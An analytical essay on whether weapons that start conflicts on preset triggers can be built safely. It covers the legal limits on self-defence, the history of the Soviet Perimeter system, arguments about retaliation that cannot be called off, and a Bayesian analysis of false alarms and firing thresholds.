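# Can machines that start conflicts on preset triggers be built safely?

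## What it means for a machine to start a conflict

A state can build a weapon that opens fire on another state's forces when conditions people set in advance are met, with nobody giving an order at the time. The condition that sets the weapon off is its trigger. Simple versions have been in service for decades, mostly guns and missiles that shoot down whatever is flying at a ship or a base. More ambitious versions, which would hit back at the attacker, exist largely in proposals and in the legal and ethical literature.

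Suppose a country stations a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles, armed with missiles, off its coast indefinitely. They are programmed to fire at the source of any attack on the country by air or sea, whether the attack has begun or is about to. Months later, two foreign warships enter the country's territorial sea, the software classifies their movements as the start of an attack, and the missiles sink both ships. No officer gave an order that day, and the two countries were at peace until the launch. The fleet has defended its country if the classification was right, but if the ships were in innocent passage, the peaceful transit that the law of the sea allows to foreign vessels, it has attacked a neighbour for no reason. Could a state build such a fleet so that it fires in the first case and almost never in the second?

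Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, credits the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh with distinguishing two uses of autonomous weapons. In the first, soldiers already at war give a weapon an objective and leave the means to it. In the second, the system is in place before any war, with no particular objective, and its programming determines whom to fight, when, where and how. Phillips's example is a system that determines when to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a sneak attack. A wrong classification by such a system can start a war that nobody chose, whereas a wartime weapon can hit the wrong building only after somebody has decided to fight. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns the wartime use. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, their introduction to a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, criticize scholars and governments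 for concentrating on the battlefield and neglecting that earlier decision.

### What exists and what does not

An automated self-defence system answers a perceived attack with force without waiting for a human order. Such systems exist in a narrow form. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) lists the American Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the Russian Kashtan and the Chinese Type 730 and Type 1130, which are close-in systems for the last stretch of an attack, along with Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome. Systems of this kind engage missiles, rockets, artillery and mortar rounds, but also aircraft and high-speed boats. The type of target matters in peacetime because hitting an aircraft, unlike hitting a missile, may kill its crew.

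These systems stay near what they protect. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, described the automated responses then in use as mostly fixed and defensive, meant to stop an incoming threat and limit the harm. They expected machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, to make possible much wider automated systems that draw on a country's whole armed forces and launch counter-attacks. The underwater fleet belongs to that wider class and remains hypothetical.

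An automatic retaliation system strikes back after an attack even if the leadership is dead or cut off. The Soviet Perimeter system is the nearest known case. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, law professor Ashley Deeks raises another possibility, a nuclear command system that determines on its own when to launch against a perceived imminent attack. That system is also hypothetical, and it would not strictly be retaliating, since its missiles would launch before any attack had landed.

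Another example is an automated response to a cyberattack. As far as Deeks and colleagues knew, most cyber defences in 2018 only protected their own systems, by putting up firewalls or cutting the connection to outside networks. A state could go further and program a "hack-back", a counter-attack that disables the computers the attack comes from. The software would have to determine whether the incoming operation was an armed attack, a lesser use of force or a milder breach of the law, then choose a response in the same legal category and keep it within limits. In the UVA Law interview, Deeks describes a harsher version, in which an attack on a state's military installations sets off implants the state has already hidden in the adversary's systems, causing physical damage. That would very likely be a use of force in the legal sense, though not every hack-back would be.

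Public information on all of this is limited, and a lack of disclosure proves little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior American defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said that it may be compelled to do so if its competitors do.

### Advice, supervision and the loop

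A decision-support system is software that advises a human who decides whether to use force. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026), a study of the law of self-defence, sorts such software into three types: descriptive software organises information, predictive software estimates what is likely to happen, and prescriptive software also recommends a course of action. According to Roscini, AI's current military role is mainly advisory. Erskine and Miller distinguish decision support, in which people remain the final arbiters of whether to resort to force, from automated self-defence, which can in effect let a machine start a conflict. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. A president with five minutes to decide and one recommendation on the screen is formally the final arbiter but may have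 little real control over the decision.

Military writers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to firing on it. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the standard American definitions, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as when a guided missile steers itself to a target chosen by its crew. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

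Applied to the underwater fleet, "in the loop" would mean that an admiral must approve each launch, and "on the loop" that the admiral sees a launch coming and has some seconds to stop it. The number of seconds matters, because Kleczkowska classes weapons as out of the loop when their operators cannot supervise and correct them quickly enough, and on that ground treats air defences already in wide use as fully autonomous. The Congressional Research Service says that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development, but the two sources differ partly in what they mean by "autonomous".

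A weapon's hardware does not always determine whether it counts as autonomous. Some weapons can already run with full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy keep them so, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A change of orders, or perhaps of a software setting, would reclassify such a weapon, and an outside observer might see no difference. The American directive also does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so the hack-back falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

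### The people behind the trigger

Kleczkowska divides the life of an autonomous weapon into development, deployment and operation, and argues that the first two stages largely settle whether its use will be lawful. During development, people decide what the weapon is for and in what circumstances it may fire. During deployment, someone switches it on at a chosen time and place. The description of such weapons as acting "without human prompts" is accurate only for operation, when human control ends. Kleczkowska also objects to the common phrase that these weapons "select" targets. They carry a library of target types and fire when sensor readings match an entry, so "detect" is more accurate.

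This is right for a weapon with a fixed library, but it needs some qualification for one that has learned from examples. The designers choose the data and the goal, while training sets the exact boundary between "attack" and "no attack", and they may not be able to say afterwards where that boundary lies. Human choices still shape it. As Deeks and colleagues observe, a state that is deeply hesitant to use force would train its system on different historical cases from a state that reads the law more permissively, and each would build its own view of its neighbours into the system.

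Any such system has the same chain of parts. It starts with indicators, the signs that the designers count as evidence of attack. For the underwater fleet, these might be radar emissions, a ship's course and speed, or the sound of a missile hatch opening. The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system treats an attack as established. Once the threshold is crossed, the system follows its standing protocol, the rules that fix what it does next, including whether and how anyone can stop it. The protocol leads to an action, such as firing two missiles at each ship. The last part is the adversary's reaction, which the designers do not control and can only make assumptions about. People choose every part before that reaction, and they also choose when to activate the system.

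Governments have long done something similar with officers through pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises subordinates in advance to use force if stated conditions arise. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, Deeks says in the UVA Law interview, and more recent presidents have let the military conduct offensive cyber operations without their approval. Deeks asks whether an autonomous defence is the same kind of delegation, made to a machine. At least one large difference is that an officer can notice that a situation is odd and wait, whereas a machine will wait only if someone has written that into its protocol.

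### When a state may use force

The rules on when a state may resort to force are called *jus ad bellum*, as distinct from *jus in bello*, the rules on how it fights. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice has held that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious, so a minor incident may be unlawful without permitting a military response. Roscini notes that the United States rejects this distinction and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. A programmer encoding these rules would have to choose between the two readings.

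Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. A response is necessary if no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. The victim need not have tried the alternatives if it could reasonably expect them to fail. Once an attack is under way, lawyers come close to presuming that peaceful means would fail, so necessity depends mostly on whether the attack is real.

Proportionality limits the size and manner of the response. On the prevailing view, a response may use only the force needed to repel the attack, and the attacker's level of violence is only evidence of how much force that is. In the *Oil Platforms* case, a mine had damaged one American warship without loss of life, and the United States responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, along with other vessels and aircraft. The Court found the operation disproportionate. A protocol that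 answered every mine strike with the same salvo would be open to the same objection.

Timing matters in two ways. Immediacy concerns how long after an attack a state may respond. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court held against the United States partly because its measures came months after the offensive they were supposed to answer had been beaten back. Imminence concerns how long before an attack a state may act, though lawyers dispute whether it may act early at all. Those who allow it usually cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote about the sinking of the steamboat *Caroline* that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An automated defence fits this formula only partly. There is no time for deliberation when the ships appear, but the vehicle's designers had years to deliberate about ships in general.

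Just war theory, an ethical tradition, overlaps with the law and adds to it. Phillips lists its criteria as just cause, right intent, legitimate authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. Last resort means that fighting is wrong if diplomacy or other less violent means would achieve the just aim. Legitimate authority means that only a state or a comparable political body may decide to go to war. Whether a state has made that decision when its system fires is disputed.

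Several of these rules directly affect design. A victim state should normally demand that the attacker stop before responding with force, unless the demand would plainly be futile, so an automated system must either send that demand itself or leave a human time to send it. The right of self-defence is also suspended once the Security Council takes measures that effectively restore peace. Roscini infers from this that a human must be able to interrupt the response. On this reading, the law presupposes some means of recall, meaning a way to stop a system after it has been activated or triggered. Other rules are harder to build in. Roscini remarks that "reasonably available" and "excessive", unlike a numerical speed limit, depend on context and on weighing different kinds of things against each other.

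### The argument from speed

A state might want such a system mainly because some attacks may arrive faster than people can deliberate. Hypersonic missiles travel at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight, which cuts the time between warning and impact. Cyberattacks can do their damage before anyone can reach a minister by phone. Some strategists speak of "hyperwar", fighting at a pace set by machines. The argument is that if a defence must wait for approval, the approval will come after the damage, and an opponent that has stopped requiring approval will win the exchange. Deeks and colleagues quote a senior Pentagon acquisitions official of the Obama years who said much the same of robots that wait for permission.

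The idea has since entered official doctrine, at least for wars already under way. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revision of its principles for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the revision describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring, and that it says the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine covers fighting but not the decision to start it, so it is evidence only of the general direction of thinking.

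The argument from speed is strong for interception, because a missile seconds from a ship will hit unless something shoots it down, and people have no time to confer. The argument is much weaker for a counter-attack. Roscini points out that the law treats immediacy flexibly, so a state under attack may take time to establish who attacked it, move its forces, or try peaceful means first. It does not lose its rights by waiting a day to respond. A fast counter-attack makes military sense only if delay would leave the state unable to respond, because the first attack would destroy its weapons or kill the people who could order their use, or if the attacker is about to strike again. The underwater fleet falls between the two cases. Sinking the warships is a counter-attack rather than an interception of their missiles, but a ship that has fired one salvo may fire another within minutes.

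## Perimeter and the case for retaliation that cannot be called off

By the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared a first strike that would kill everyone who could order a counter-attack. David Hoffman, a former Moscow correspondent who wrote a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin feared the Pershing II missiles NATO was preparing to put in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and the Americans leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The Soviets responded with Perimeter, a system for launching a nuclear counter-strike if nobody in Moscow is left to order one.

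### From activation to launch

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) pieced together how Perimeter works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. First, the general staff, the highest military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station, probably in a bunker 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that the general staff holds to stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own authority. From then on, the station can order a launch without hearing from the general staff again.

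Electronic devices at the station then check whether communications with the general staff have broken off and whether there have been nuclear explosions nearby. If both have happened, the equipment forms a launch order with the unlock codes and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.

Communications rockets carrying radio transmitters stand ready at those sites, in silos or on mobile launchers. They record the order, launch themselves, and fly over the country's missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to fire. The nuclear missiles below can then launch without any action by their crews. The rockets are needed because an attacker would target the ordinary lines of communication early on.

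On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. According to Blair, it was a rehearsal of the whole chain. The general staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which then flew within radio range of the SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan. One SS-18 then launched toward a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, gives the same date, launch sites and interval. The exercise is good evidence that an order could travel through the whole system. It provides little evidence about whether the detectors could tell an American attack from something else, because there was no explosion to detect.

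### How automatic it was

Blair described a system that people start but that then runs almost automatically. Only a small team has to be at the radio station, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

Hoffman gives people a larger role. In his account, three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow with a checklist of three conditions. The system must be switched on, contact with the Kremlin and the commanders must be lost, and seismic and other evidence must point to nuclear strikes. If all three hold, the officers have authority to launch. Hoffman says Soviet planners also drew up a version without the officers, but thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. One of his sources was Valery Yarynich, a communications expert who worked on Perimeter in its final phases. Yarynich had visited the bunkers, Hoffman recalls in West Hawaii Today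 (2012).

Insiders also contradicted one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), printed an interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Korobushin said in December 1992 that the system would launch every surviving missile and that nobody needed to push a button. Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the automatic trigger "was never realized". He said that his team had designed it and two senior officials had approved it, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

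*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book on Russia's arsenal edited by the analyst Pavel Podvig, supports the view that humans control Perimeter. A leader who receives a warning can issue a "preliminary command", which connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through. The leader can also authorise retaliation in advance, probably at the same time. A command centre may then launch with its own codes, provided that its equipment confirms the loss of contact with the leader and detectors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. The planners rejected a version with a timer. Once someone had activated it, the communications rockets would have taken off unless a stop order arrived within a set period. This would have let the leadership cancel after a false warning, but the planners worried that the stop order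 might not work. The chapter concludes that, by all indications, they never deployed this version.

These accounts are not fully independent, because the chapter in Podvig's book draws mainly on a later book by Blair and on Yarynich's writings. Blair also seems to have changed his view. *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett 2016), a RAND Corporation study of accidental nuclear war, cites Blair's 1995 book for the view that the Soviet Union only partly deployed the automatic procedures. Surikov is probably the most useful witness, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. On balance, it seems likely that people remained part of the launch process.

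It is less clear how much the officers could decide. An officer in the bunker would know that the detectors had registered an explosion and that the lines were dead, but little else. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, a philosophical defence of autonomous weapons, observes that some human roles in the decision loop follow such strict rules that a machine could fill them. The role of a duty officer with a three-point checklist comes close to that. Still, an officer can refuse, and the planners who kept the officers evidently saw some value in that.

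Little is public about the system today. The Russian defence ministry says it entered service in 1986 (Ryabikhin, 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*), and in 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed that it was still on combat duty. Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed report that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software. Its condition has probably varied. Blair (1997) warned that Russia's warning and command systems were deteriorating, while The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was.

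### The American alternative

The United States dealt with the same fear mostly by delegating authority to people. Eisenhower's grant of authority to seven military officials was an early example. Blair describes similar arrangements, in place from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, that let American commanders order nuclear retaliation if they had lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Perimeter checks for nearly the same two conditions. Blair calls the arrangement America's own version of the doomsday machine, with less technology and more people authorized to launch.

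Unlike a detector, a commander with pre-delegated authority can consider who set off the bomb. But pre-delegation spreads the power to start a nuclear war, and in a real emergency the decision may fall to someone quite junior. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, the host asks whether that person would be a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. A leader can also keep the decision and make the order conditional. The Moscow Times reported in the Yeltsin years that the president could use his codes to order either an immediate strike or one that would go ahead only if someone verified that missiles were on the way.

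### What waiting prevents

There is a serious argument that Perimeter made accidental war less likely. Hoffman says that it let a Soviet leader pass the decision on instead of having to order a launch within six to ten minutes. Barrett adds that the intended audience may have been Soviet generals more than Americans. If the generals trusted the system to retaliate whatever happened, they might accept it instead of striking first or launching on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed.

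Suppose a satellite reports twenty American missiles on their way to Moscow. Without Perimeter, the leader has a few minutes to choose between launching, which starts a nuclear war if the report is false, and waiting, which may leave nobody alive to order retaliation if it is true. With Perimeter, the leader can activate the system and wait. If the report was false, the detectors register no explosions and the general staff can switch the system off. If it was true, the country can still retaliate, though only with the missiles that survive the first strike.

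Perimeter waits for an explosion before retaliating, which protects against the kind of radar and satellite errors that caused several false alarms during the Cold War. A system meant to stop an attack before it lands cannot have that protection. The underwater fleet from the previous section, programmed to fire on ships that are about to attack, would rely on the kind of sensor warning that Perimeter was designed not to act on until an explosion confirmed it.

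It is doubtful that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient in practice, since neither Korobushin nor Surikov described a leadership that planned to wait for explosions before firing. Korobushin told Hines that the rocket forces had prepared to launch while an attack was still in flight. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and the order to fire took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leadership could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. The Soviet Union spent billions of rubles on that ability. Surikov went further, saying that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not trust their own command system and missiles to survive an attack and respond. Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side would have started a nuclear war.

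### What still goes wrong

Some errors get past both tests. Barrett describes a crisis in which Russian leaders have activated Perimeter and the bunker's communications are already failing because of heavy traffic and cyberattacks. Terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Washington and another in the Moscow region two minutes later. The second blast triggers the detectors and cuts the lines to headquarters. The official in the bunker has felt the explosion but knows nothing about Washington, and has an hour to launch at the United States. An attack by a third country such as China could look much the same, since it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications.

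In this scenario one event satisfies both conditions, because a nuclear explosion near Moscow is likely to cut communications as well, whoever caused it. The second test therefore adds little once the first is positive. Two independent tests would be much safer than one. If each gave a false result on one day in a thousand, both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. The second test also doesn't help identify the attacker. Perimeter can establish fairly well that a nuclear weapon has gone off in Russia, but its designers had to assume that the weapon would be American.

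Barrett's list also includes meteorites, which can produce light and pressure waves like those of a nuclear blast. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one a year reaches 20 kilotons. After one such explosion over the Pacific in 1990, the Pentagon took months to identify the cause. The danger is real but tiny, because the area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is only about one part in 16,000 of the earth's surface. A 20-kiloton explosion should occur there about once in 16,000 years, and it would be dangerous only if the system was on and communication lines were down at the time. Terrorism and attacks by third countries deserve far more attention, although nobody can calculate their frequency in this way.

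When Hines asked about accidental triggering by an earthquake, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would come on only in a crisis. Keeping it off removes most of the risk in quiet years. But in a crisis, communications are overloaded and officers expect an attack, and Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch, though unknowable, clearly rose then. A crisis can also last a long time. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who joined the same interview, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and had kept someone on duty every night. There is no evidence that Perimeter was on throughout those years, but a leadership with that outlook could have found reasons to leave it on.

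### The argument for a threat nobody can withdraw

The case for Perimeter so far has been that it gives leaders time, but the more general case for automatic retaliation is that it makes a threat believable. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up its freedom of choice. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so an attacker may doubt that it would retaliate. The attacker has no reason to doubt this if the government has given up the power to hold back.

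The strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its extreme in the same year. As Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) recounts, he imagined a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth. It would detonate them automatically if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Most strategists then expected any nuclear war to be total and unstoppable, and Kahn used the machine to show how absurd that was as a plan, not to recommend building one.

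The philosopher Gregory Kavka turned the problem into a paradox in 1978. In his example, a government can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, but retaliation would kill millions of innocent people to no purpose. Forming the intention seems right, since it will probably prevent the attack and nobody will have to act on it, but acting on it would be wrong. It can therefore be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. In practice, decent leaders who know they would not retaliate also cannot sincerely intend to.

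David Gauthier, another philosopher, replied in the 1980s that we should judge whole strategies rather than single acts. If threatening retaliation and being ready to carry it out had the best expected results when the leader adopted that strategy, then retaliating is rational even after deterrence has failed. Many philosophers reject this. Once the missiles have landed, the strategy has already failed, and it is hard to see why anyone should still follow it. The usual answer is that a state must retaliate to keep its later threats credible, but as MacIntosh points out, there will probably be no later threats after a nuclear apocalypse. MacIntosh prefers the answer that people who adopt a strategy come to care about carrying it out, so doing so no longer goes against what they want.

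A machine makes the dispute about rationality less pressing, because leaders only have to switch it on and need not form an intention that they would later abandon. MacIntosh suggests that it may be rational and moral to arrange for something that one could not rationally or morally do oneself. The moral problem remains, however, because whoever activates an automatic system accepts some chance of killing millions of people, by retaliation or by mistake, and cannot reconsider later.

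### When reconsidering is a mistake

MacIntosh lists many situations in which it would be wrong to build in a chance to reconsider, three of which matter here. In what MacIntosh calls resolute choice cases, the benefit comes from being known as someone who will not reconsider. In doomsday machine cases, only a weapon that nobody can recall will deter. The third group covers weapons that could have a recall channel, such as a radio link, but would be less safe with one because an enemy might hack it.

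MacIntosh argues that people who knew from the start that compassion would tempt them to call off the weapon should not give in to it at the last minute, but that they may be obliged to reconsider if they learn that the facts are different, for instance that many more people will die than they expected. Learning that there was no attack would surely be a reason to reconsider. A recall channel that lets leaders correct such a mistake also lets them give in to pity or fear, and engineers cannot easily build one that allows only the correction. MacIntosh's argument is therefore a good reply to the worry that leaders will lose their nerve, but it does not show that a state should give up the means of correcting a false alarm.

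Hacking is a more practical worry. An adversary who could forge a stop order could attack without fear of retaliation, and one who could take over the system might be able to use it. But removing the recall channel leaves other parts of the system vulnerable. Perimeter must receive an activation message, and it treats a dead line to the general staff as evidence of war, so anyone who cuts that line meets half of its trigger conditions. Barrett notes that a network separate from the internet can still be infected. In 2008 a flash drive in a military laptop carried a foreign intelligence agency's virus into classified American systems. A state that gives up recall to keep hackers out should therefore show that its detectors and activation channel are harder to attack than the recall channel would have been.

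Even MacIntosh wants an off switch in the longer run. MacIntosh thinks the mistake with landmines was laying them without a plan to deactivate them, even though anyone could foresee that peace would come. An armed fleet that stays at sea indefinitely would repeat that mistake.

### How rare false firing has to be

MacIntosh also defends threats to do things that would be impermissible to carry out, such as nuclear retaliation. Such a threat is permissible only if it is almost certain to work and the weapon is extremely unlikely to go off by accident or through misuse. MacIntosh doesn't say how unlikely this must be, but a simple calculation gives a figure.

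If an attack and a false firing are equally bad, the system lowers the expected loss, and so is worth having, only if it reduces the yearly chance of attack by more than the yearly chance that it fires falsely. If deterrence cuts the risk of attack from 0.2% a year to 0.1%, the chance of a false firing must stay below 0.1% a year, or once in a thousand years on average. At that limit, the chance of at least one false firing in forty years would be about 4%.

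The calculation assumes that a false firing and an attack are equally bad. If a false firing is twice as bad, the limit falls to 0.05%. The risk is also not spread evenly over time. A system that is on for one week of crisis a year could run its whole 0.1% risk in that week, when its detectors and communications are under most strain. The figures for the chance of attack are invented. Nobody can measure *a* or *b*, let alone the small difference between them, and demonstrating a value for *f* is also hard. The calculation also ignores how the adversary may respond, perhaps by building a system of its own.

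Counting the victims of retaliation changes the result most. Suppose that the state would not have retaliated without the system, that retaliation kills as many people as the attack, and that lives on both sides count equally. With the system, an attack is half as likely but leads to twice as many deaths. Expected deaths are therefore the same with or without it, and even a very small chance of false firing makes them higher with it. A government that counts only its own citizens would reject this calculation, but it would leave Kavka's objection to killing the innocent unanswered.

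Deterrence also requires the adversary to know about the system, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War. Yarynich told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity". Hoffman guessed, without proof, that Soviet leaders feared the Americans would target the system if they learned of it. In the calculation, a secret system leaves *a* and *b* equal, so deterrence cannot justify any rate of false firing. The argument about haste still applies, because the leader deciding whether to wait knows about the system. A secret Perimeter would be worth having if it prevented more mistaken launches on warning than it caused mistaken retaliations. That is possible, but it is hard to be confident because the Soviet Union kept investing in launching under attack.

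Automatic retaliation would be less useful for the underwater fleet than for Perimeter. Two warships are unlikely to destroy a government, so the country could still order a counter-attack the next day, and its neighbours know that. Automating the response would therefore add little to deterrence. If it lowered the yearly chance of attack from 0.2% to 0.19%, it would prevent an average of one attack every ten thousand years, and the fleet could fire falsely no more often than that without starting more conflicts than it prevented.

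## False alarms, missed attacks and where to set the threshold

A trigger is a kind of detector, so it can give a false alarm or miss a real attack. A fleet allowed at most one false firing in ten thousand years needs very strong evidence before it fires, and the more evidence it needs, the more real attacks it will miss.

Suppose the fleet's software scores every approaching warship from 0 to 100 on its course, speed and radar emissions. Attackers would mostly score high and innocent ships low, but some scores would overlap. A captain in innocent passage may test a targeting radar, and an attacker may approach slowly with the radar off. If the fleet fires only on ships that score above 80, it ignores the radar test but also misses the quiet attacker. If the threshold is 50, it catches more attackers but also sinks more innocent ships. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing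 the other, so to reduce both, the designers need sensors or software that better distinguish attackers from innocent ships.

Missile warning involves the same trade-off. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, but other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere can look similar. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, wrote that the American system had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its operators, and that achieving this balance was a continuing problem. In 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless signals and changes to the sensors, and another 78 about detected objects that might have threatened North America.

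A designer can also reduce false alarms by accepting a later warning. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that Soviet warning satellites used infrared wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs. The absorption blocked most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and the ground, but it also hid a missile until it had climbed to between 10 and 40 kilometres, depending on the wavelength. This delayed the warning by roughly a minute.

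### The rule for firing

Let *p* be the base rate, the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the sensors. Let *F* be the harm done by firing when there is no attack, and *M* the harm done by holding fire when there is one. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, *L*, how many times more likely the evidence is during an attack than without one.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new odds of attack. They are the old odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *L*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *M* times the probability of attack, and firing has an expected cost of *F* times the probability of no attack. Firing is therefore better only when the new odds are greater than *F*/*M*, which rearranges to:

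*L* > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

The system should fire only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against an attack multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false launch to the harm from a missed attack. If attacks are rare, or a false launch would be much more harmful than a missed attack, the evidence has to be overwhelming.

*M* is only the harm that firing would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm from the attack. For a gun that shoots down missiles, *M* is the loss of the ship and its crew, while *F* may be some wasted ammunition, or the loss of an airliner if the gun mistakes one for a missile. For a fleet that sinks warships after they have fired, *M* is only the damage from their next salvo, and *F* may be a war. The fleet should therefore require far stronger evidence before firing than the gun does, even if both use the same radar.

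The rule also allows for only two choices, firing or doing nothing, when it is often better to wait for more evidence. Barrett contrasts launch on warning with a slower nuclear posture, launch under attack, which requires more warning information from more independent sensors. Waiting for the extra evidence makes a false launch less likely but leaves less time to respond.

### Why a good sensor gives mostly false alarms

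Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Most people would call that an excellent sensor. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900.

In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there will be on average one attack and 100 false alarms. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1%. The alarm raises the probability of an attack almost ten-thousandfold, but the starting probability is so low that an attack is still unlikely.

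Adding a second sensor of the same quality reduces false alarms if the system fires only when both sensors give an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and the chance that a double alarm is real rises to about 99%. But the share of missed attacks also rises, from 1% to about 2%, because the system now misses an attack if either sensor does.

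Requiring two sensors to agree loses much of its benefit if one event can set off both, as with Perimeter's two tests. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that sets off both. A false double alarm then occurs about once in 100,000 days, and the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 9%.

| Arrangement | Real alarms in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm is real | How bad a missed attack must be, compared with a false launch, to justify firing |
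|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 101 times as bad |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | About a hundredth as bad |
| Two sensors sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 0.98 | 10 | 9% | 10 times as bad |

Even if the sensors share only one false alarm in a hundred, a double alarm has about a 49% chance of being real. Making each sensor more accurate helps little if the shared causes remain.

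Warning networks try to make their sensors' errors independent by using sensors that rely on different physics. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor and a radar detects a solid object in flight, so a trick of the light that fools the satellite should not fool the radar. Barrett points out two kinds of event that defeat this arrangement. One is a fault in the computers and lines that carry the sensors' results. The other is a real missile with a harmless or unrelated purpose, which both sensors would correctly detect, such as a conventionally armed long-range missile that the United States has fired at a third country.

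In a crisis, the base rate of attack rises, but so does the rate of false alarms. Barrett notes that minor alarms also count in a crisis, if staff cannot resolve them before the leadership has to decide. If the chance of attack is one in a thousand per day and false alarms stay at their usual rate, an alarm from the single sensor is about 91% likely to be real, which seems to justify a lower threshold. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, that falls to about 50%. A trigger with a fixed base rate will therefore be wrong in either peace or crisis, and one that adjusts its base rate needs some measure of how hostile the adversary has become.

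### The cost ratio as a political judgement

The base rate and the likelihood ratio are, at least in principle, matters of fact, but the cost ratio, *F*/*M*, is a value judgement. No measurement can establish how many sailors killed by mistake are as bad as a port destroyed because the defence held its fire, or whether foreign sailors count as much as one's own. Somebody has to make that judgement, and in an automated system it is expressed as a number.

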